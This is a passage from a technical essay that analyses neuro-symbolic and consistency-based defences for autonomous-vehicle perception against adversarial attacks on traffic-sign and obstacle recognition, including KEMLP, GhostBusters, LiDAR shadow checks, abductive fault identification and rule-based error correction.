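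This design helps less with speed limit signs than with stop signs. The signs for 20, 50 and 120 have the same border, so a border detector can't catch the error when the main model reads a 50 as 120. Only the number reader can catch it, and it uses the same image as the main model. KEMLP also outputs its chosen answer without raising an alarm. To use it as a consistency check, an engineer would have to flag the cases where its answer differs from the main model's.

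### A bound that assumes independent errors

Gürel and colleagues also derived a lower limit on the accuracy of such a system. In its simplest form,

accuracy ≥ 1 − exp(−2n(α − ε)²).

There are n permissive and n preventive detectors, so n = 5 means ten in all. The truth rate α is the chance that a detector provides evidence when it should, as when a permissive detector finds the octagon on a stop sign or a preventive detector finds no octagon on another sign. The false rate ε is the chance that it provides evidence when it shouldn't, for example when a preventive detector misses the octagon on a stop sign.

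With α = 0.8 and ε = 0.2, the formula gives 0.51 for n = 1 and 0.97 for n = 5. The guarantee improves quickly as n grows because detectors that err independently are rarely wrong at the same time, so a majority of ten mediocre detectors is usually right.

The assumptions are strong. All detectors have the same α and ε, and attacks change neither. Stop signs make up half the pictures. The main model is right on every ordinary picture and wrong on every attacked one. There are equal numbers of both, so it is right half the time and its answer gets a weight of zero. Most importantly, once the true sign is fixed, a mistake by one detector does not make a mistake by another more likely.

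The proof also contains a mistake. It adds up the contributions of 2n detectors but allows for the random variation of only n. The corrected lower limit on accuracy is 1 − exp(−n(α − ε)²), which gives 0.30 for n = 1 and 0.83 for n = 5. Under the same assumptions, with a coin toss to settle ties, the detectors' exact accuracy is higher, at 0.80 for n = 1 and 0.98 for n = 5. With many detectors, however, the published formula can overstate their accuracy.

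Another theorem gives a condition that guarantees the system beats the main model. If the main model is right on half the inputs and the detectors have the same α and ε as before, the condition requires eleven detectors of each type. A tighter version in the appendix still requires eight. The system that Gürel and colleagues tested had one permissive and one preventive rule for each sign, so the theorems do not explain its results. Neither theorem establishes provable robustness.

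### When one sticker fools every detector

Suppose a single sticker fools all the detectors in a share c of attacked pictures, and their errors are independent in the rest. If c is 20%, ten detectors with the rates above have an accuracy of 0.8 × 0.98, or about 78%, on attacked pictures. A thousand detectors would reach 80%, but no number could exceed it, because the limit is 1 − c. If the sticker always fools every detector, accuracy is zero however many there are.

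KEMLP's detectors could fail together for several reasons. Both octagon detectors use the edge pixels that GrabCut extracts, so a sticker that makes GrabCut lose the edge of the sign would deprive both of their evidence. The binary detectors also have the same basic design as the main network. Gürel and colleagues show examples in which GrabCut still finds the border after an attack on the main model, but those attacks did not target GrabCut.

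An engineer can measure how dependent two detectors' errors are by counting how often detector A fails, how often B fails and how often both fail on a set of attacked pictures. If each fails on 20% of the pictures and the errors are independent, both should fail on about 4%. If both fail on 18%, the second detector adds almost nothing. The attacks must target the detectors too, because attacks aimed only at the main model will make the detectors look more independent than they are.

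### What the 2021 experiments showed

The table gives KEMLP's accuracy in per cent with a standard main network.

| Test | Main model alone | KEMLP |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pictures, twelve signs | 99.4 | 98.3 |
| Stickers on stop signs | 5 | 87.5 |
| Pixel attack on the main model, strength 8 | 43.1 | 71.8 |
| Pixel attack on the main model, strength 32 | 3.6 | 26.1 |
| Pixel attack on a copy of the whole system, strength 8 | 60.5 | 76.2 |
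| Pixel attack on a copy of the whole system, strength 32 | 24.3 | 37.5 |
| Natural fog | 76.2 | 78.1 |
| Altered contrast | 57.6 | 72.4 |

The sticker test used only 40 pictures of stop signs. The main model classified two correctly and KEMLP classified 35, though a sample this small is compatible with a true accuracy for KEMLP anywhere between about 73% and 96%. The team added the stickers digitally, so the test did not involve changes in viewing angle or lighting. The stickers came from an earlier attack on the same main network, and nobody had redesigned them to hide the octagon.

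A simpler defence, retraining the main network on pictures with small patches over part of the sign, did slightly better in this test. The retrained network scored 90% without detectors and 100% with them.

In the pixel attacks, the attacker can change every colour value in the picture by up to the stated strength, on a scale from 0 to 255. These tests used 3,888 pictures of the twelve signs, so chance affects the results much less. At strength 32, KEMLP was still wrong on nearly three quarters of the pictures.

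The direct pixel attacks targeted only the main model. Parts of KEMLP, such as GrabCut, provide no gradients for an attacker to follow. To attack the whole system, the team therefore trained a single network to imitate its answers and attacked that network instead. KEMLP did better against this attack than against the direct one, with 76.2% at strength 8 compared with 71.8%. But the main model also did better, which suggests that the attack on the imitation was weaker, so the result doesn't show that KEMLP resists attackers who know about its detectors. A determined attacker would try to mislead GrabCut and the detectors themselves, and no test covered this.

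The detectors can reduce accuracy under attack when the main model is already robust. A main model trained on pictures attacked at strength 16 scored 70.1% against the strength-32 attack on the imitation, and adding the detectors lowered this to 68.4%. But that training had also reduced the main model's accuracy on ordinary pictures to 84.5%, and the detectors raised it to 94.7%.

The figures are probably somewhat optimistic, because Gürel and colleagues tried eleven values of β from 0 to 1 and reported the best results for each table. The best value was 0.4 for the stickers, 0.8 for the direct pixel attacks, and 0.2 for the attacks on the imitation and for natural corruption. A carmaker has to choose β before knowing the attack. The team also reports consistent gains across 46 attacks and corruptions with β fixed at 0.5, so tuning can't account for the whole improvement.

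The small gain in fog is consistent with the detectors failing from a shared cause. Fog obscures both a sign's outline and its contents, so every detector loses evidence.

### Networks with the same foundations

In *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Monteuuis and Petit (2026), researchers at the chip company Qualcomm, have since measured how well attacks built for one model work on others. They compared object detectors, which draw boxes around objects, with segmentation models, which trace their outlines. They built a separate attack against each of eleven models and ran all the models on the same 1,000 street scenes. The scores below are mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and measures how well a model finds and labels objects. A backbone is the large first part of a network that turns the picture into features.

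| Model | Task | Backbone | No attack | Attack built against the first model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | boxes | ResNet-50 | 30.2 | 0.2 |
| Mask R-CNN | outlines | ResNet-50 | 19.8 | 1.5 |
| Faster R-CNN | boxes | Swin-T | 31.8 | 17.0 |
| Mask2Former | outlines | Swin-T | 21.0 | 9.4 |

Giving the second model a different task hardly protected it if it shared the first model's backbone. With a different backbone, it kept about half its score, even on the same task. An engineer who wants a shape detector to fail independently of the sign classifier should therefore build the two on different backbones, even though sharing one would save computing power.

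Chen and colleagues' check counts a box and an outline as consistent if they have the same label and overlap enough, for example by 50%. The program divides the number of consistent pairs by the number of objects each model found, takes the harmonic mean of the two shares as the score, and raises an alarm if the score is low. If one model finds ten objects, the other finds eight, and six pairs are consistent, the shares are 0.6 and 0.75, and the score is 0.67.

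This worked well even for models with the same backbone. The attack made both models detect false objects, but different ones, so their outputs disagreed and the score sometimes fell to zero. For each of the 30 pairs of models, a randomly chosen attacked picture scored lower than a randomly chosen ordinary one more than 85% of the time, and the best result was 99.9%.

Two models can thus both be wrong and still expose the attack, if their errors differ. The attacker in these tests sought any error and targeted one model at a time. An attacker who targeted both models together would try to keep the consistency score high by making them produce the same false label at the same place. For a speed limit, a digit reader and a sign classifier would both have to output 85.

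In Shafiee Sarvestani, Schmidt and Roohi (2026), in *NeuroShield*, the dependence is greater still.

The sign classifier and the detectors of shape, colour and symbols all use the same 512 numbers, which a shared backbone calculates from the picture. An attack that changes those numbers can therefore change both the label and the supposed evidence for it. Training the network to follow the rules was not enough on its own to protect it. Under a strong pixel attack of strength 8, it scored 19.9%, compared with 25.5% for a plain network.

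When the researchers also trained on attacked pictures, accuracy rose to 56.0% with the rules, compared with 38.7% without them. That comparison is unreliable because the network without rules scored only 4.5% on ordinary pictures, so its training had evidently gone wrong. With a weaker attack in training, the network without rules worked normally, and the rules raised accuracy under the strong attack from 35.0% to 42.7%.

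### A stop sign rule learned from two pictures

KEMLP uses hand-written rules. *Explainable and Trustworthy Traffic Sign Detection for Safe Autonomous Driving* (Chaghazardi, Fallah and Tamaddoni-Nezhad, 2023) instead uses inductive logic programming to learn rules from examples. The program searches for a logical rule that covers the positive examples and excludes the negative ones. Ordinary image-processing tools first turn each picture into facts, such as "this sign is red", "its shape is an octagon" and "it has a word close to 'stop'".

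The learning program Metagol needed one stop sign and one other sign to find a rule that classified the remaining ordinary pictures perfectly. An older program, Aleph, needed eight of each. Both found the same rule, that a sign is a stop sign if it contains a word that closely matches "stop".

The team then tested the rule on four groups of stop signs altered by two published attacks. The rule recognised every sign, while a neural classifier recognised none in two of the groups, 6.6% in the third and 66.6% in the last. The groups seem to have been quite small, since 6.6% is about one picture in fifteen.

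The learned rule ignores shape and colour, so the whole decision depends on the text reader, even though the paper presents the method as robust because it uses shape, colour and text, as people do. The attacks targeted neural classifiers that use the whole sign as input, and they left the word legible. An attacker who knew the rule would cover or alter the letters. The rule would also accept a bus stop sign with the word "stop" on it. Requiring an octagon would prevent this.

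The learner left out the octagon because the word alone separated its examples. To get a rule that uses several properties, an engineer would have to add examples such as a bus stop sign, or a stop sign with an illegible word. If the new rule requires both the octagon and the word, an attacker can still keep a real stop sign from being detected by spoiling either one, but if it accepts either, a false sign needs only one of them to pass. KEMLP's weights allow a compromise between these two rules.

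### Projected signs and changes over time

A projected sign can have the right shape, colours and text, so it takes other evidence to expose it. *Phantom of the ADAS* introduced GhostBusters, a check for such signs that needs only the camera. After an object detector has found a sign, four small networks each examine one aspect of it:

- the context network sees the surroundings with the sign itself blanked out, and judges whether a sign belongs there;
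- the surface network looks for textures such as bricks or leaves showing through the sign;
- the light network sees only brightness, because a projection often gives off more light than a real sign;
- the depth network sees how parts of the picture move between frames, which differs between near and distant objects.

A fifth network learns to combine their findings, so GhostBusters has no explicit rules, but it relies on the same idea as KEMLP. The developers found that at least two of the four networks disagreed on 90% of the pictures, and that all four together worked better than any smaller group. In a test with 5,108 pictures, GhostBusters caught 99.4% of the projected signs without a false alarm, compared with 97.6% for a single network.

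The developers had set the threshold to produce no false alarms, which partly explains why the test found none. Even if every test picture had shown a genuine sign, the result would only show that the false-alarm rate is below about 0.06%, or 600 in a million readings. The genuine signs came from night drives in a city, and the projections from nine surfaces, so the result may not hold in other conditions.

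GhostBusters would not have caught McAfee's taped sign, which was a real sign in a normal place with normal depth and lighting. So GhostBusters complements a digit reader or a map rule but can't replace either.

Having the right sensors is not enough if no program compares their readings. In one demonstration in *Phantom of the ADAS*, a Tesla Model X braked for an image of a pedestrian projected onto the road, even though the car also had radar and ultrasonic sensors, which measure distance, and there was no solid object for them to detect.

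Later work looks for inconsistencies over time and between cameras. *AD²* (2026) trains a classifier on pictures from three cameras with overlapping views at two successive moments. An attack may disturb one camera's picture without changing the others to match, or may change between moments in a way real scenes do not. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) supports checking for changes over time, because recognition of an altered stop sign became highly inconsistent as the car approached. A rule that a sign keeps its identity from frame to frame could flag this. Strong sun glare also made recognition of the altered sign inconsistent, so an engineer could not tell from the alarm alone whether the sign or the weather caused it.

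### Comparing the camera with LiDAR

LiDAR measures distances with laser pulses and produces a cloud of points in three dimensions. It therefore responds to different attacks from a camera, but attackers can deceive it too, for instance by creating points for a car that is not there. *Shadow-Catcher* (2020) tests such objects with a rule from physics. A solid object blocks the laser, so there should be almost no points in the region behind it. If the LiDAR is mounted at height H and an object of height h stands at distance d, the length of this shadow on the ground is

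l = d × h / (H − h).

An object 1 metre high, 10 metres from a LiDAR mounted 2 metres high, casts a shadow 10 metres long. If that region contains many points, the supposed object did not block the laser and is probably false. Real shadows contain a few stray points, so the system uses a second classifier to distinguish a false object from an attack that adds points behind a real object to make it look false.

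Some attacks pass a simple comparison between the camera and the LiDAR. In a frustum attack, the attacker moves an object in the LiDAR data directly towards or away from the car. From the camera's viewpoint, the object hardly moves, so its box still matches the one in the camera image. Hallyburton and Pajic (2025), in *Assured Autonomy with Neuro-Symbolic Perception*, calculated that an attacker could shift a vehicle by more than 40 metres while the two boxes still overlapped by over 90%.

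Their proposed defence compares relations between objects, using a scene graph for each sensor. A scene graph lists the objects in a scene and the relations between them, such as "in front of", "near" or "left of". A program first tests each graph against physical and common-sense knowledge, so an impossible arrangement raises an alarm even if it appears in only one graph. It then matches the objects in the camera's graph with those in the LiDAR's graph and looks for relations that differ.

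In Hallyburton and Pajic's detailed example, a simulated street contains a nearby car, a van and a bicycle further away, and a distant truck. A large pretrained model builds a scene graph from the camera image. Hand-written geometric rules derive the relations in the LiDAR graph from the positions of the boxes. Without an attack, the two graphs agree. When the attacker moves the van away from the car, its box still fits the camera image, but its relation to the truck now differs between the graphs, which exposes the attack.

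This shows that the comparison can work, but the authors call the work a feasibility study and give no detection or false-alarm rates. In the case study, they tested only the comparison between sensors and left the common-sense stage for future work. The comparison depends on the pretrained model judging depth correctly from a flat picture, and the authors warn that noisy or incomplete graphs can lead to false conclusions. It would presumably miss a smaller shift that left the van in the same relation to everything around it. Large pretrained models are too slow and costly to run in a car, so the authors plan to train smaller ones for the task.

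For speed limits, LiDAR can confirm that a physical sign stands beside the road, which would expose a sign projected onto a distant wall. But only a camera can read traffic signs, as Chen and colleagues point out, so every detector that reads the digits depends on the same kind of image. Independent evidence that the posted limit is 35 and not 45 has to come from elsewhere, such as a map or a second sign further along the road.

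## Deciding which output is wrong after a conflict

Suppose the camera reads 65 mph on a street that the map lists as urban, with a limit of 35. At least one is wrong, but the violation alone does not show which. The system can reject the camera's reading and do without one. It can replace the outputs with the most probable combination that the rules allow. It can follow a fixed ranking of its sources, for example by always preferring the map. Or it can search for the set of errors that best explains all the evidence.

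Rejection avoids a wrong answer but leaves the car without a limit. Ranking the sources always gives an answer, but that answer is right only when the preferred source is. In the earlier example of a million readings, outdated map entries caused 3,000 of the 5,090 conflicts between camera and map. A car that always used the camera's reading would be right in 59% of these conflicts, and one that always used the map's would be right in 41%. Each source is right more than 99% of the time overall, but both figures are poor because a conflict arises only when one source has failed.

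### Looking for the smallest set of faults

*Monitoring of Perception Systems* (Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone, 2022) distinguishes fault detection, which is finding that something is wrong, from fault identification, which is finding what is wrong. A test that compares two obstacle detectors can fail because either detector is wrong or because the test itself gave a false alarm. To identify the fault, a program combines the results of several tests and looks for the smallest set of faults that could have produced them.

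For a speed limit, the third source might be the last sign the car passed. Suppose the camera reads 65 while the map and the last sign both give 35. A single fault in the camera would explain the conflict, whereas if the camera is right, the map and the last sign must both be wrong and happen to give the same number.

Antonante and colleagues adapt a result about computers with many processors to show how much redundancy is needed to identify wrong outputs. If n sources can fail, and each test compares two of them, the tests can be guaranteed to identify at most (n − 1)/2 simultaneous faults. With comparisons between every pair, three sources are enough to identify one fault, and five are enough for two. This assumes that a comparison always fails when exactly one of its two sources is wrong.

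The smallest explanation can still be false. At roadworks, the camera may correctly read a temporary limit of 35 while the map and the last sign both give 55. The program would then identify the camera as faulty, even though it is the only source with the current limit. The map and the last sign are wrong together because both describe the road before the work began. Antonante and colleagues also have a probabilistic version that looks for the most likely set of faults instead of the smallest. An engineer could use it to give this pair of faults a higher probability.

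Abductive learning searches for which outputs to change so that the rest fit the rules, and this search can take a long time. Each output can be right or wrong, so ten outputs give 1,024 possible sets of errors, and the program has to check each set it tries against the rules. According to *Efficient Rectification of Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Inconsistencies by Abductive Reflection* (2024), this usually limits the method to fewer than ten outputs.

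A check on one sign has only four or five outputs, so the limit hardly matters. For larger systems, Antonante and colleagues use integer programming, a standard technique for optimising yes-or-no decisions, which can handle tens to hundreds of possible faults. They evaluated their monitors in a simulator on obstacle detection in Apollo, Baidu's driving software, using 18 tests that compared the outputs of the camera, LiDAR, radar and sensor fusion. The monitors typically ran in under five milliseconds, and in realistic scenarios they gave enough warning to stop the car before an accident.

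### How a correction can spread an error

*Does Symbolic Knowledge Prevent Adversarial Fooling?* (Teso, 2020) uses a small example to show that correction by logic can turn one wrong output into two. Two pictures each show a handwritten digit from 1 to 4, and the system knows that the digits add up to 5. The true digits are 1 and 4. The network can read the first picture clearly but can barely read the second. An attacker then alters the first picture to look like a 2.

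| Probability of each digit | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First picture, no attack | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| First picture, attacked | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Second picture | 0.2497 | 0.2497 | 0.2497 | 0.2510 |

Without the rule, the system takes the most probable digit for each picture. It answers 1 and 4 before the attack and 2 and 4 after it, so the attack causes one error. With the rule, the system multiplies the two probabilities for every pair of digits, discards the pairs that do not add up to 5, and rescales the rest. Only two pairs keep any probability:

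| Pair | Before the attack | After the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 4 | 0.9 × 0.2510 = 0.226 | 0.1 × 0.2510 = 0.025 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.1 × 0.2497 = 0.025 | 0.9 × 0.2497 = 0.225 |
| Total | 0.251 | 0.250 |

After the attack, the system answers 2 and 3 with 90% confidence. Both digits are now wrong, even though the rule is true and the attacker did not change the second picture.

The totals in the last row are the probabilities the network gives to answers that obey the rule. A violation score based on these totals would rise only from 0.749 to 0.750, too little to reveal the attack. Checking the top labels against the rule would reveal it, because 2 + 4 = 6 breaks the rule and 1 + 4 = 5 does not.

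The simpler test succeeds here partly by luck. In the second picture, the digit 4 leads the others by only about 0.001. If 3 had been slightly ahead, the test would have raised a false alarm before the attack (1 + 3 = 4) and missed the attack (2 + 3 = 5). The underlying problem is that the second picture is unreadable. If the network had given 4 a probability of 0.97 and the other digits 0.01 each, the total would have dropped from 0.874 to 0.106, and the correction would have restored 1 and 4. Correction tends to change the less certain output, so it can fail when an attack makes a false output very certain.

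The same thing can happen with a road sign. Suppose a car is on an urban street with a limit of 35, and one network reads the sign while another estimates the road type from the same camera. An attack makes the sign network give 65 a probability of 0.9 and 35 a probability of 0.1. It is dusk, and the road-type network gives "urban street" 0.52 and "motorway" 0.48. The invented state's urban cap forbids 65 on an urban street, so the most probable remaining combination is 65 on a motorway, at 81% after rescaling. The car now has the wrong road type as well as the wrong limit, and the wrong road type also affects any other function that uses it, such as one that anticipates pedestrians.

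If the road type comes from a map that is right 99% of the time, the correction instead gives 35 on an urban street, with 91% probability. The violation score is also more useful here than in the digit example. With the uncertain road-type network, the attack raises the score from 0.05 to 0.47, because the cap forbids only one combination. Whichever test the engineer chooses must run on the original outputs, since the corrected ones always obey the rules.

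Teso concludes that making one network robust is not enough, because a successful attack on any of the others can spread through the rules. He also concludes that an attacker who knows the rules may be able to change a chosen output by altering a picture very slightly, even if that output comes from a different picture.

### Rules learned from a network's mistakes

The methods described so far distinguish between sources only by their probabilities. But each network tends to fail in particular circumstances, which a program can learn from examples. *Rule-Based Error Detection and Correction to Operationalize Movement Trajectory Classification* (Xi, Scaria and colleagues, 2023) introduced error detection and correction rules for this purpose. *Probabilistic Foundations for Metacognition via Hybrid-AI* (Shakarian, Simari and Bastian, 2025) later reviewed the method and worked out its limits.

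A detection rule has the following form, where ∨ means "or":

Predicts(x, a) ∧ (Cond₁(x) ∨ Cond₂(x) ∨ …) → Error(x)

If the network gives picture x the label a and any of the conditions holds, the label is wrong. A correction rule also supplies a replacement:

Predicts(x, a) ∧ Cond(x) → Correct(x, b)

Shakarian and colleagues give the example of a network that names a car's make and country. If it outputs both "Toyota" and "US", a detection rule marks "Toyota" as an error, and a correction rule might change it to "Dodge".

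People propose candidate conditions, and a program selects the useful ones for each label. The candidates can come from knowledge of the subject, from other models or from the network's other labels. Xi and colleagues classified GPS tracks as walking, cycling, bus, car or train, and one of their conditions was a speed above the maximum in the training data.

Choosing the conditions for a detection rule involves a trade-off between precision and recall. For the label "limit 65", precision is the share of the network's "limit 65" labels that are correct, and recall is the share of real 65 signs that it labels "limit 65". A detection rule only removes labels, so it cannot raise recall. The engineer therefore sets a maximum loss of recall, ε. The program discards every condition that would exceed this limit, adds the remaining condition that catches the most errors, and repeats both steps until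 no conditions are left.

If P is the precision and R the recall before the rule, s the share of the label's readings that the rule flags, and c the share of flagged readings that are errors, then

loss of recall = (1 − c) · s · R / P.

Precision rises only if errors are more common among the flagged readings than among all readings with that label, that is, if c > 1 − P.

Suppose the network reads 1,000 signs as 65 and is right about 900 of them, and there are 1,000 real 65 signs in all. Precision and recall are both 90%. A rule flags 80 of the readings, of which 50 are errors. Removing the flagged readings leaves 920, of which 870 are right, so precision rises to 94.6% and recall falls to 87%.

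Correcting the 80 flagged readings is harder. Thirty of them are in fact 65. Suppose another 25 are 55, and the last 25 are spread over other limits. The flag is useful because most of these readings are wrong, but changing them all to 55 would make only 25 correct, while leaving them alone would keep 30 correct. Shakarian and colleagues give this as the reason detection is often easier than correction. A well-trained network has already picked the most likely label, so without new information its second choice is usually worse.

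Xi and colleagues' results fit this explanation. For three networks, the rules detected errors with F1 scores of 0.875, 0.969 and 0.984. When the team also applied the correction rules in a test with all five types of travel, accuracy rose from 0.747 to 0.760 for the first network and from 0.751 to 0.763 for the second. It stayed at 0.755 for the third, whose errors were the easiest to detect.

*Error Detection and Constraint Recovery in Hierarchical Multi-Label Classification without Prior Knowledge* (Kricheli, Vo and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to pictures with a broad and a specific label, such as "tank" and "T-14". The program had to learn which labels belong together, for instance that "T-14" is wrong when the broad label is anything but "tank". Its rules detected errors better than a second neural network trained for the same job, with F1 scores of 83.2% against 80.2% on military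 vehicles and 77.8% against 69.0% on a selection from ImageNet.

Contradictions between labels explain only a small part of this success. Among the 1,621 test pictures of military vehicles, the network's two labels contradicted each other in 126, but the specific label was wrong in about 740. Checking for contradictions could therefore catch at most 17% of these errors. The rest of the detections must have come from the other conditions, which used the outputs of additional models. A logical rule may therefore get most of its evidence from other models.

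The source of a condition matters even more under attack, because the program learns from ordinary mistakes. A rule that distrusts blurred signs would not help against McAfee's tape, since the taped sign was sharp. Shakarian and colleagues call a condition distribution invariant if it still points to errors when the kind of picture changes, and they give contradictions between labels as one example. A reading of 65 on an urban street is suspicious even if the training data included no taped signs.

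### Choosing which models to believe

When several networks process the same scene, applying a detection rule to each one removes some labels, but the remaining labels may still conflict. *Consistency-based Abductive Reasoning over Perceptual Errors of Multiple Pre-trained Models* (Leiva, Ngu and colleagues, 2025) treats this as abduction, or inference to the assumptions that make the observations consistent. Each assumption has the form "accept model i when it reports class c", and a hypothesis is a set of these assumptions. An object receives a label if an accepted model reports that label and no detection rule marks the label as an error.

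The mutual-exclusion rule forbids assigning two classes to the same object. The engineer sets a limit δ on how much the final labels may break this rule. Of the hypotheses within that limit, the program picks the one that assigns the most labels. Leiva and colleagues maximise the number of labels because they assume that the models are well trained, so the best explanation should reject as few of the models' outputs as possible. Maximising labels also counteracts the loss of recall from the detection rules.

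Suppose one model trained in rain and another trained in fog each process images of eight signs. On four signs, both report 35. On two, the rain model reports 65 and the fog model 35. The rain model misses the last two, which the fog model labels 35. Accepting everything gives ten labels with two conflicts. Rejecting the rain model's 65s leaves eight labels and no conflict, while rejecting the fog model's 35s leaves six labels. If δ allows no conflicts, the program therefore rejects the rain model's 65s. If δ allows conflicts up to 20% of the labels, the program keeps all ten, and a tie-breaker selects the label with the higher confidence for each disputed sign.

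The fog model is selected because it labels more signs, which does not prove that it is right. It would also be selected if it reported 35 for every sign. When there is only one sign with two conflicting readings, either choice yields one label, so the tie-breaker determines the result. A car usually encounters a single disputed sign, and the tie-breaker is a weak defence when an attack produces high confidence.

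Leiva and colleagues tested the method on simulated aerial pictures of a city with four classes: pedestrians, vehicles, nature and construction. They trained six detectors, one without weather effects and each of the others in a single condition such as rain or snow, and ran them on 15 test sets with mixed weather. They tried an exact search that used integer programming and a quicker search that made its choices one at a time. The exact search had the best F1 score on all 15 sets. On average, its F1 was 13.6% higher in relative terms than the best single detector's, and its accuracy was 16.6% higher.

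The test was easier than real use in an important way, because the team matched detections to the simulator's correct boxes to decide which ones belonged to the same object. A real car would not have these boxes, so its software would have to determine whether two detections refer to one sign or two.

### A version for attacked models

*Adversarially Robust Abductive Fusion of Pre-trained Transformer-based Perception Models* (Leiva, Ma et al., August 2026) replaces the hand-written conditions, such as whether a pedestrian's box lies on the street, with one that each model learns from its own training data. A detector represents every object internally as a list of 1,024 numbers. For each class, the program groups the training examples into three clusters and records their centres. It then measures a new object's distance from each of the twelve centres, and a small classifier turns these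 distances into a probability of error. An object labelled "vehicle" that lies close to the pedestrian centres is suspicious. On the test sets the paper compares, the learned condition's F1 scores were within 0.002 of those for the hand-written conditions.

The attack in this study picks objects at random. For each one, it forces three of the six models to report the same wrong class. The table gives average F1 scores over the 15 test sets for both studies.

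| Test | Best single model | Vote | Exact search | Quick search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 detectors, no attack | 0.42 | 0.20 | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| 2026 detectors, no attack | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| 2026 detectors, 40% of objects attacked | 0.44 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| 2026 detectors, 90% of objects attacked | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

The 2025 study compared abduction with a weak baseline, a vote that scored lower than the average single model. The 2026 study used a better vote, which chose the most common label among the models that had detected the object and settled ties by confidence. Without an attack, this vote did as well as abduction. The studies also used different detectors, but the comparison suggests that a well-designed vote would have removed much of the advantage reported in 2025.

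Abduction had a clear advantage only under heavy attack, and the form of the attack probably helped it. The attack changed the labels directly and left the pictures unchanged, so a pedestrian relabeled "vehicle" still had the internal numbers of a pedestrian. The learned condition detects exactly this mismatch. Tape on a real sign would change the internal numbers along with the label. The team also removed detections that matched no real object before combining the models, which again required the correct answers.

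A second dataset paired a detector for ordinary images with one for infrared images. The two almost never disagreed about an object's class, so abduction had almost no conflicts to resolve. Abduction and the vote both scored 0.672, just below the 0.680 of the infrared detector alone. When an attack changed one detector's label on 90% of the objects, abduction scored 0.395 with the exact search and 0.410 with the quick search, while the vote scored 0.376.

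The exact search took 264 to 349 seconds for each of the 15 weather sets, which contained thousands of objects. The quick search took about 1.4 to 3 milliseconds per object. Only the quick search looks practical in a moving car, but it kept much less of the advantage under the heaviest attack.

### What the car does in the meantime

The car needs a speed even while the conflict is unresolved. Antonante and colleagues mention switching to a fail-safe mode or handing control to a human, but they leave the choice open because it depends on the fault and the system. *Metacognitive AI* (Wei, Shakarian and colleagues, 2024) describes a general pattern in which one function monitors the system and decides whether to use the main function or an alternative. For a speed limit there are several alternatives, and each is dangerous in some situations.

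Keeping the last trusted limit would have worked for the Belgian Tesla, which had correctly read 30 before the screen showed 50. It fails where the limit really changes. If the disputed sign stands at the edge of a village, a car that keeps the old limit may enter at 55 mph. At that speed it covers more than 120 metres in five seconds, so the old limit should expire quickly.

Choosing the lower limit protects pedestrians when the candidates are 35 and 65 mph in a town. Even if the camera reads the higher limit and has a 59% chance of being right, as in the earlier example, the lower limit is the better choice if driving too fast does more than about 1.4 times as much harm as driving too slowly. That is very likely on an urban street but much less certain on a motorway, where a vehicle travelling at 65 mph gets 13 metres closer every second to a car doing 35 mph ahead of it. An attacker could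 also exploit this response by putting up a fake sign with a low limit.

How hard the car brakes also matters. Slowing from 65 to 35 mph at 3 m/s² takes 4.5 seconds and 100 metres, and the driver behind sees no reason for it. At 1 m/s², it takes 13 seconds and 300 metres. A reasonable compromise is that the car never accelerates because of a disputed limit, slows gently towards the lower one, and brakes hard only for a separate reason, such as a pedestrian. Under this policy, McAfee's Tesla would not have sped up towards 85.

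Using the map's speed limit works well when mud covers the sign, but at roadworks it could send the car past the workers at the normal speed. The system can prevent this by letting the map lower the limit read from a sign but never raise it. An outdated map entry can still make the car drive too slowly where the limit has gone up.

A warning to the driver, such as the question mark in European cars, carries little risk in itself, but drivers may stop noticing a symbol that appears often and usually means nothing. If the car controls its own speed, the warning also does not determine how fast the car should go until the driver reacts.

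Handing over control has the same gap, and a distracted driver may take over without understanding the situation. Handovers would also be too frequent, about one every four days at the conflict rate in the earlier example, usually because of an old map entry. A driverless taxi has nobody to hand over to. In both cases the car has to use one of the other methods to hold a cautious speed until another sign resolves the conflict, and it can save the disputed frames for retraining.

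## Retraining the network on its violations

Suppose a car has saved the frame in which its network read the taped 35 sign as 85. Developers can use this frame for retraining in three ways. They can add a constraint penalty to the loss, which makes rule-breaking outputs less probable. They can have a program infer by abduction what the output should have been, and train the network on that label. Or they can pay a person to label the frame 35. The penalty takes the least work but provides the least information, because it indicates that the output conflicts with a rule without giving the right answer.

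### A penalty with two ways out

The rule that a limit of 85 mph implies a motorway shows the problem in numbers. With the earlier probabilities, a = 0.9 for "limit 85" and b = 0.1 for "motorway", the chance of a violation was a(1 − b) = 0.81 for independent outputs, so the rule holds with probability 0.19. A common penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the rule holds:

L = −ln(1 − a(1 − b)) = −ln 0.19 = 1.66.

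Training changes the network in whatever direction lowers L. The gradients give that direction:

∂L/∂a = (1 − b) / (1 − a(1 − b)) = 0.9 / 0.19 = +4.74

∂L/∂b = −a / (1 − a(1 − b)) = −0.9 / 0.19 = −4.74

Training therefore pushes "motorway" up exactly as hard as it pushes "limit 85" down. The penalty drops to 0.09 whether a falls to 0.1 or b rises to 0.9. If b rises, the network still reads 85 on an urban street and also misclassifies the street as a motorway.

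The balance gets worse when the false reading is very confident. Training adjusts the scores from which the probabilities are computed. If each output has its own score, the push on the score for "limit 85" is proportional to 1 − a, and the push on the score for "motorway" is proportional to b. With a at 0.99 and b still at 0.1, training pushes the road type ten times as hard as the speed limit. Training on an attack that produces high confidence would therefore mostly change the road type, which was correct.

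Van Krieken, Acar and van Harmelen (2020), in *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Implications*, studied this choice using the rule that all ravens are black. When a network reports a raven that isn't black, a supervisor can conclude that the bird was black, that it was not a raven, that both outputs were wrong, or that it is a real exception. The researchers point out that things that are neither black nor ravens are far more common than ravens, so "raven" is the most likely mistake. Similarly, hardly any road signs show 85, so "limit 85" is the more likely mistake in the road example. Both conclusions depend on knowing how common things are, which the formula doesn't include.

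On ordinary pictures, the penalty has the opposite fault. Suppose a normal street sign has a = 0.01 and b = 0.05. The rule is almost certainly satisfied, but training still pushes "limit 85" down slightly, and about twenty times as hard as it pushes "motorway" up. About 45 such pictures together push "limit 85" down as hard as the one violation above does, and a training set has thousands of them. The network can end up never reporting 85, even on State Highway 130.

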